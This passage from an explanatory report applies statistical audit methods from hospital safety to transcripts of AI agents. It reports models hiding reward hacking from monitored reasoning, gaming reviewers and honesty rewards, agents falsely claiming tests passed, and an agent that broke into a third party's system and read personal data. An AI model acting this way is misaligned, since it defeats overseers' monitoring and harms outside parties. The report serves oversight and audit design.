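Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches' findings to estimate how many items both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

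For agents, suppose a trigger review finds 40 failures in a set of transcripts and a separate search finds 30, with 20 appearing on both lists. The trigger review found two-thirds of the failures in the other search. If it also found two-thirds of all failures, the total is 60:

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two searches together found 50 different failures, which leaves about ten that neither found. For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives a total of 59.5.

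The calculation assumes that finding a failure by one method makes it no more or less likely that the other method will find it. This is often false, because an obvious failure is easy for both methods to find. Suppose the company really has 2,160 failures, and they divide as follows:

| | All failures | Trigger fired | User reported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 1,000 | 900 | 80 | 72 |
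| Quiet failures | 1,160 | 300 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 2,160 | 1,200 | 90 | 75 |

Capture-recapture gives an estimate of 1,200 × 90 / 75, or 1,440 failures, which is a third fewer than the real total. The triggers' sensitivity would seem to be 83% instead of 56%. The triggers caught most of the failures users reported because users mainly reported obvious ones.

Capture-recapture is more likely to underestimate the missed failures when the same people repeat the search. The expert team in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* found 34 drug injuries in each of its two reviews, and 32 appeared in both. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 36.1, which suggests the team missed almost nothing, but the team may have overlooked the same injuries both times.

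Two methods can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This happens when each finds kinds of failure that the other rarely detects. With no overlap, the basic formula divides by zero, so it cannot produce a total from Classen and colleagues' table, which lists each method's events with no apparent overlap.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on missing log entries. Software replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro cut off two logs for 15 to 45 seconds. A separate ledger counted every action, typically a little over 300 per run, so the true number was known. One estimate combined the two logs with a record of the system's final state, which the interruption did not affect. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs (97%). Technical faults ruled out another 23 runs, and counting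 all of those as misses lowers the rate to 90%.

A second estimate used only the two logs that had failed together. It was 54 actions too low on average, and its interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, but nothing in the output indicated this. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The success rate fell to 19%, while the intervals widened only slightly.

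Matching failures by run and step number is safer than matching them by how alike they look. When Theodoro matched log entries by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, different actions could look like the same one. In one simulated environment, the success rate was 40% with this kind of matching and 95% with exact identifiers. An auditor could make a similar mistake by counting two false test reports as one failure because they look alike.

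Two models that read the same transcript are a poor pair for capture-recapture because they may make the same mistakes. A transcript review and a search of database logs would be a better pair, since they are more likely to miss different failures. Even then, the estimate can only supplement the sample of untriggered transcripts. If both methods are more likely to find obvious failures, auditors should treat the estimated total as a minimum.

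### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

Auditors may also want to know whether the untriggered runs contain kinds of failure that nobody has seen. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next untriggered run shows a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs sampled. If the three failures in the untriggered sample are all different, that chance is about 3 in 600, or 0.5%. If all three are alike, the estimate is zero, though 600 transcripts are too few to rule out other kinds. In that case, a single new trigger might catch most of the failures that the existing triggers missed.

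*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that gives an upper limit on this chance. An ordinary 95% limit assumes that auditors choose the sample size in advance. If they instead check after every transcript and stop when the limit looks low enough, they are more likely to stop too early. The new limit remains valid whenever they stop. On real coding sessions from SWE-chat, it was tighter than a standard Good-Turing limit, even one that allowed for only a single check.

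The basic method requires correct failure labels and a random sample of runs from the same mix of tasks that the agent will face in use. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where the task mix differs or a cheap model does some of the labelling. Auditors also need a rule for deciding when a failure is new. One rule the paper suggests is to count a failure as new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. In a trigger audit, auditors could instead count a failure as new if no trigger on their current list, including those added during the audit, would have fired.

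### When failures are too rare to estimate

Random sampling is a poor way to find the failures that may worry a company most. Auditors can use the rule of three in reverse to estimate how many transcripts they must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Random transcripts to read | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10,000 hours |
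| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1 million hours |

The example company would need 15 months to produce three million runs, and its auditors would then have to read them all. For incidents as rare as those in Anthropic's wider scan, about 1 in 69 million transcripts, the auditors would have to read around 200 million runs.

Finding one failure in three million randomly chosen transcripts would also leave the rate very uncertain, anywhere from about 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 120 million. A model could read the transcripts, but even with a specificity of 99.9% it would raise about 3,000 false alarms while looking for perhaps three real cases.

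It is reasonable not to rely on estimation when the largest sample the team can review would contain, on average, fewer than about three examples of the failure. For a sample of 600 transcripts, this excludes failures that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200 runs. If the company's agents broke into an outside system once in every 10,000 runs, there would be about 20 break-ins a month, but a random sample of 600 runs would have only a 6% chance of including one.

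If even one case of a failure would be serious, auditors should search every available record for signs of it, such as a connection to an unapproved address. They can report the number of confirmed cases as a minimum, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many cases the search missed.

Auditors can partly test the search by adding artificial transcripts that contain the failure. If they add 60 and the search finds them all, then by the rule of three, it probably misses at most about 5% of similar cases. Real failures may look different, so people who did not design the search should write the test cases. Some cases should involve an agent that uses an unusual command or gives a convincing but false account of what it did.

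## Repeating the audit and comparing results over time

Griffin and Resar designed the Global Trigger Tool to track harm over time, and hospitals have tried this for years with mixed results. A company might likewise repeat its audits to see whether its agents are getting safer.

### Harm rates over several years

*Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) tracked harm from 2002 to 2007 in the ten North Carolina hospitals where Sharek and colleagues tested reviewers. Those years fell within a decade of extensive efforts to improve patient safety. The hospitals' own reviewers found 588 harms in 2,341 admissions, or 25.1 per 100. Harm per patient day fell by about 1% a year, too little to distinguish from no change.

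The 95% interval for that trend runs from a 6% fall to a 4% rise each year. From the first year to the last, this compounds to between a 27% fall and a 22% rise. The study therefore rules out a dramatic improvement, but there could still have been a useful one. The outside reviewers found that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, or about a third over the whole period, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

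The reviewers read the records in random order instead of year by year. This is worth copying because if they grew stricter or more tired as the work went on, records from every year would have been affected alike.

Rutberg and colleagues also found no significant change in the share of patients harmed in Linköping between 2009 and 2012, even though the hospital had introduced infection control programmes, rapid response teams and hygiene checks on every ward. They suspect that staff were slow to adopt these measures. But the audit covered only 20 records a month, or 240 a year. With about a fifth of patients harmed, that share would have had to fall by nearly half from one year to the next for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

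*Monitoring adverse events in Norwegian hospitals from 2010 to 2013* (Deilkås, Bukholm and colleagues, 2015) combined reviews of 40,851 records from nearly all of Norway's hospitals. The share of patients with an adverse event fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 13.0% in 2013, during a national safety campaign. If the fall was real, about 18,000 fewer patients a year suffered harm.

Most of the decline was in the mildest category, which includes bruises that needed only a plaster. Without that category, the rate went from 8.8% to 7.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Reviewers who gradually lost patience and began to skim the nurses' notes would miss many mild injuries, which could produce the same pattern. The Norwegian teams met every year to compare how they applied the tool and saw no widespread change, but Deilkås and colleagues could not rule out such a change or attribute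 the decline to the campaign.

### One hospital, one year, two harm rates

Two audits of the same hospital can differ substantially even when the hospital has not changed. In *Does increasing the size of bi-weekly samples of records influence results*, Mevik, Griffin and colleagues (2016) drew two samples from the same patients, all discharged from a Norwegian hospital trust in 2010. One sample had ten records every two weeks and the other had 70.

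| | Small sample | Large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 240 | 1,680 |
| Adverse events | 45 | 447 |
| Events per 1,000 patient days | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| 95% interval | 20.3 to 36.4 | 35.8 to 43.1 |
| Patients with an event | 12.5% | 20.5% |

If the trust had used the small sample one year and the large one the next, it would have reported a 45% rise in harm that never happened.

Mevik and colleagues attribute the difference to sample size, but a larger random sample makes a rate more precise and doesn't generally make it higher. A small sample can easily give too low a rate by chance, though a gap this wide would occur only about one time in 50.

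The two audits also differed in how records were reviewed and sampled. The small sample went through the usual review by two nurses and a physician. In the large one, a single nurse or physician read each record, and the three reviewers then discussed their findings. The large sample also took a set number of records from each hospital service, so small services were overrepresented. Adjusting for differences between the services widened the gap. The two teams agreed well on a test set of 50 records, which makes the reading method a less likely cause but does not rule it out.

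Small samples also raise false alarms. Hospitals usually plot their results on a control chart, which marks how far a rate can stray from its average by chance. For a share p measured on n records, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With ten records and an average of 12.5%, the upper limit is about 44%, so a fortnight's rate would exceed it only if at least five of the ten patients had suffered harm. In Mevik and colleagues' charts, the small sample produced a rate outside its limits, but the large sample from the same weeks did not, so the small sample's result was probably due to chance.

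Precision depends on how many transcripts reviewers read, and hardly at all on their share of the total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a company whose agents complete 200,000 runs a month needs about 2,300 random transcripts in each round, or roughly 770 hours of reading at 20 minutes each. Mevik and colleagues suggest reading 8 to 10% of all hospital discharges, which for this company would mean at least 16,000 transcripts a month.

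### Comparing two hospitals or two companies

Comparisons between organisations are harder still. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) combined 54 studies covering 194,470 admissions in 26 countries. The average was 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but individual results ranged from 2.5 to 140. A new study of this kind would be expected to find between 5.4 and 164.7 per 100 admissions (the prediction interval).

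Some of this variation reflects the patients, and some reflects the way researchers measured harm.

| Feature of the study | Adverse events per 100 admissions |
|---|---|
| Average age above 70 | 63.7 |
| Average age 70 or below | 25.9 |
| Wider definition of harm than the Global Trigger Tool's | 55.3 |
| Similar definition | 29.0 |
| Reviewers with experience of record review | 40.9 |
| Reviewers without experience | 12.4 |

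Experienced reviewers reported more than three times as much harm as inexperienced ones. Eggenschwiler and colleagues tested each study feature separately, so part of that gap could come from other differences between the studies. For example, teaching hospitals had higher rates than other hospitals, but studies that mixed the two had lower rates than either, which hospital type alone can't explain. Half of the studies did not state whether their reviewers had any experience, and 82% did not state whether they counted harm from omitted care.

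Studies with weak or poorly described methods also tended to report less harm. The Sicilian programme described in *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* found an adverse event in only 6.6% of 14,706 records, compared with an average of 26% in the meta-analysis. It seems at least as likely that the programme's 71 teams missed many adverse events as that Sicilian hospitals are safer than most.

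Published failure rates are an unreliable way to rank AI companies because more careful audits find more failures. The company with the least careful auditors could easily rank first, and a company that improved its audit would seem to get worse. A fair comparison would need a single team to read transcripts from all the companies in mixed order, with one definition of failure and similar tasks. Without that, a published rate is useful mainly to the company that produced it, and only if the company keeps its method the same.

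### What changes between two audits of agents

Keeping the method consistent is harder when auditing agents than when auditing hospitals. Between audits, a company may replace the model behind its agents, add tools, gain new customers and switch to a different model reviewer. As users gain experience, they may also revert more of the agent's bad changes, so triggers that depend on a person's reaction will fire more often even if the agent makes no more mistakes.

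Changes in the mix of tasks may affect the comparison most. In this invented example, the agent gets better at both short and long tasks, but its users give it more long ones.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: share of runs | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Round 1: failure rate | 1.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Round 2: share of runs | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Round 2: failure rate | 0.8% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

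The overall failure rate rises by 40% even though the agent fails a fifth less often at each kind of task. Auditors can correct for the change in the mix of tasks by applying the second round's failure rates to the first round's mix, which gives an overall rate of 1.6%. The correction works only for differences that the auditors have recorded. If the long tasks also became harder, the improvement would still look smaller than it was.

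Changes in monitoring can make comparisons over time misleading in the same way. Anthropic says it expanded its checks on training from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every training environment, and extended its monitoring of internal agents after the July incidents. It also found that staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. Each of these changes should increase the number of problems it finds, even if its models' behavior stays the same.

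Adding new triggers can change the number of failures confirmed in triggered transcripts even if the agent fails as often as before. The estimated total, which includes failures from the untriggered sample, is better for tracking changes over time because it should not depend on which triggers the auditors chose. However, its confidence interval is wide and will hide small improvements.

A company can also avoid most of these difficulties when it introduces a new model. For a few weeks, it can assign incoming tasks at random to the old model or the new one, and have the same reviewers read transcripts from both without knowing which model produced them. Because the tasks, users, triggers and reviewers are then the same for both models, any difference in failure rates larger than chance would explain must come from the model. The comparison shows whether the new model fails more or less often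 than the old one, which is what the company most needs to know before it completes the switch. It does not show whether the service as a whole is safer than it was a year ago.

### Using old transcripts to detect reviewer drift

Reviewer drift is a gradual or sudden change in how reviewers judge the same evidence. Hospital review teams drift as people leave or tire. A model reviewer can drift suddenly when its developer updates it or an auditor rewords its instructions.

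The remedy is to keep a fixed set of old transcripts and have the current reviewer judge them again in every round. In the following invented example, reviewers read 2,000 random transcripts in each round, and the company changed its model reviewer between rounds.

| | Old reviewer | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from round 1 | 100 failures (5.0%) | 70 failures (3.5%) |
| Transcripts from round 2 | not read | 80 failures (4.0%) |

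The original reviewer found a failure rate of 5.0% in the old transcripts, but the new reviewer finds 3.5% in the same transcripts and 4.0% in the new ones. Changing reviewers therefore lowered the measured rate by 1.5 percentage points, while the agents' failures rose by 0.5 points. Without the second reading of the old transcripts, the company would report that failures fell from 5.0% to 4.0%.

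The reviewer's effect is more certain than the change in the agents because both reviewers judged the same transcripts. If the new reviewer dropped 35 of the old verdicts and added five, the 95% interval for the reviewer's effect is a fall of about 0.9 to 2.1 points. The change in the agents could range from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 1.7. The company cannot conclude that its agents got worse, but it no longer has evidence that they got better.

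Re-reading does not show whether the old reviewer raised 30 false alarms or the new one missed 30 failures. To find out, people have to read the transcripts on which the two disagree.

The comparison also assumes that the new reviewer is as lenient with new transcripts as with old ones. It may not be, especially if the agents now use unfamiliar tools or write in a different style. If the old reviewer is still available, it can read the round 2 transcripts and fill the empty cell in the table. If the assumption holds, both reviewers should show about the same change between rounds. A company can often keep an old model and its exact instructions to make this check possible.

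Reviewers should receive the old transcripts mixed with the new ones, with dates and model names removed. Nobody should use the old transcripts to train the reviewer or write its instructions, because it might then reproduce the old verdicts from memory. The old set will become dated, so auditors could replace a quarter of it each round and still have plenty of overlap for the comparison. They will need permission to keep these transcripts well beyond a 30-day retention limit.

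### When findings feed back into training

Companies want to train their models not to repeat the failures an audit finds. But this training can also teach a model to avoid whatever the auditors look for, so that later audits find fewer failures even though the model fails just as often.

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it disclosed that a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without properly doing the task, had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning,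 while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An auditor's conclusion would have depended on what the triggers searched for. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, from 100 to 126 (the middle row below), the number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

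| What the auditor counts | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | down about 10% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |

A trigger that searched for hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while the problem grew. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have caught only 64% of the hacks, down from 89%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. These are only two small runs, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

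Like Google, Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised its model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It discovered this in spring 2026 and traced it to several errors in its training software. In April it stopped changing its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

Models can learn to satisfy an auditor through their visible reports as well. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training after its Mythos Preview model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. That habit would defeat the mechanical rule from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which does not count a success claim if the final message contains a hedge. An agent that added "some cases may need further checking" to every report would almost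 never set off the trigger, whether or not it had run the tests.

Fixing the conditions that taught the model to cheat is usually safer than penalising signs of cheating. Removing a reward for cheating reduces the incentive to cheat without creating any particular incentive to hide it. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

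Auditors should also withhold some triggers and some confirmed cases from the people who train the model. If the triggers used in training detect fewer failures over time but the withheld triggers do not, the model has probably learned to avoid setting off those used in training. Charts of results should mark the date when findings were first used in training, because rates from before and after that date may not measure the same thing.

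### After a confirmed failure

Each confirmed failure also needs its own response. For the payment form, someone has to run the missing tests and fix whatever they reveal. The developer who accepted the change needs to know what the agent claimed, what the transcript shows and which version of the code is affected. If the fault reached customers or other companies, the company should tell them too, without waiting for the audit to finish.

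The example company's auditors read one in 20 of the triggered transcripts, so for every failure they confirm, there are probably about 19 more in the triggered transcripts they didn't read. After confirming a serious failure, the company should search all its stored transcripts for the same pattern and notify the people affected in those cases too.

Reviewers then investigate why the failure happened. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes a blame-free review meeting that must end with a corrective action, a named person responsible for it, a deadline and a follow-up plan. Reviewers also treat missing logs or an unknown model version as weaknesses to correct.

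The proposal classifies each case in four steps, the first of which it calls the trigger. There the word means the condition that exposed a weakness, not a clue in a record. Anthropic's January incident might be classified like this:

- **Trigger:** the target machine was unreachable, so the agent could not complete the exercise.
- **Mechanism:** a software fault stopped the agent from giving up, and it looked for other machines to attack.
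- **Consequence:** it broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information.
- **Corrective action:** testers confirm that every exercise can be solved before they start it.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to make that check. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. A false statement about the environment can give the model a reason to doubt that the systems it reaches are real.

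There is little evidence yet that such meetings would make AI systems safer. Two of the proposal's authors classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but real cases with incomplete logs will be harder to classify. *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training adapted from Morbidity and Mortality*, a protocol for a randomised hospital trial, describes a stronger test. Researchers will turn reviewed cases into training exercises and compare hospital staff who receive this training with a control group, using a trigger tool to measure the result. They plan to count every hospital stay with at least one trigger as an adverse event, without confirming any harm, so false alarms could hide a real improvement.

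A company could run a similar trial with confirmed failures as the outcome. It might require agents in half of its engineering teams, chosen at random, to attach the test server's log to every claim that tests passed. Reviewers would compare the rate of false reports between the two halves during the same months. For a failure too rare to measure this way, the company can replay the original run many times from just before the mistake, with and without the repair, and count how often the agent repeats the mistake.
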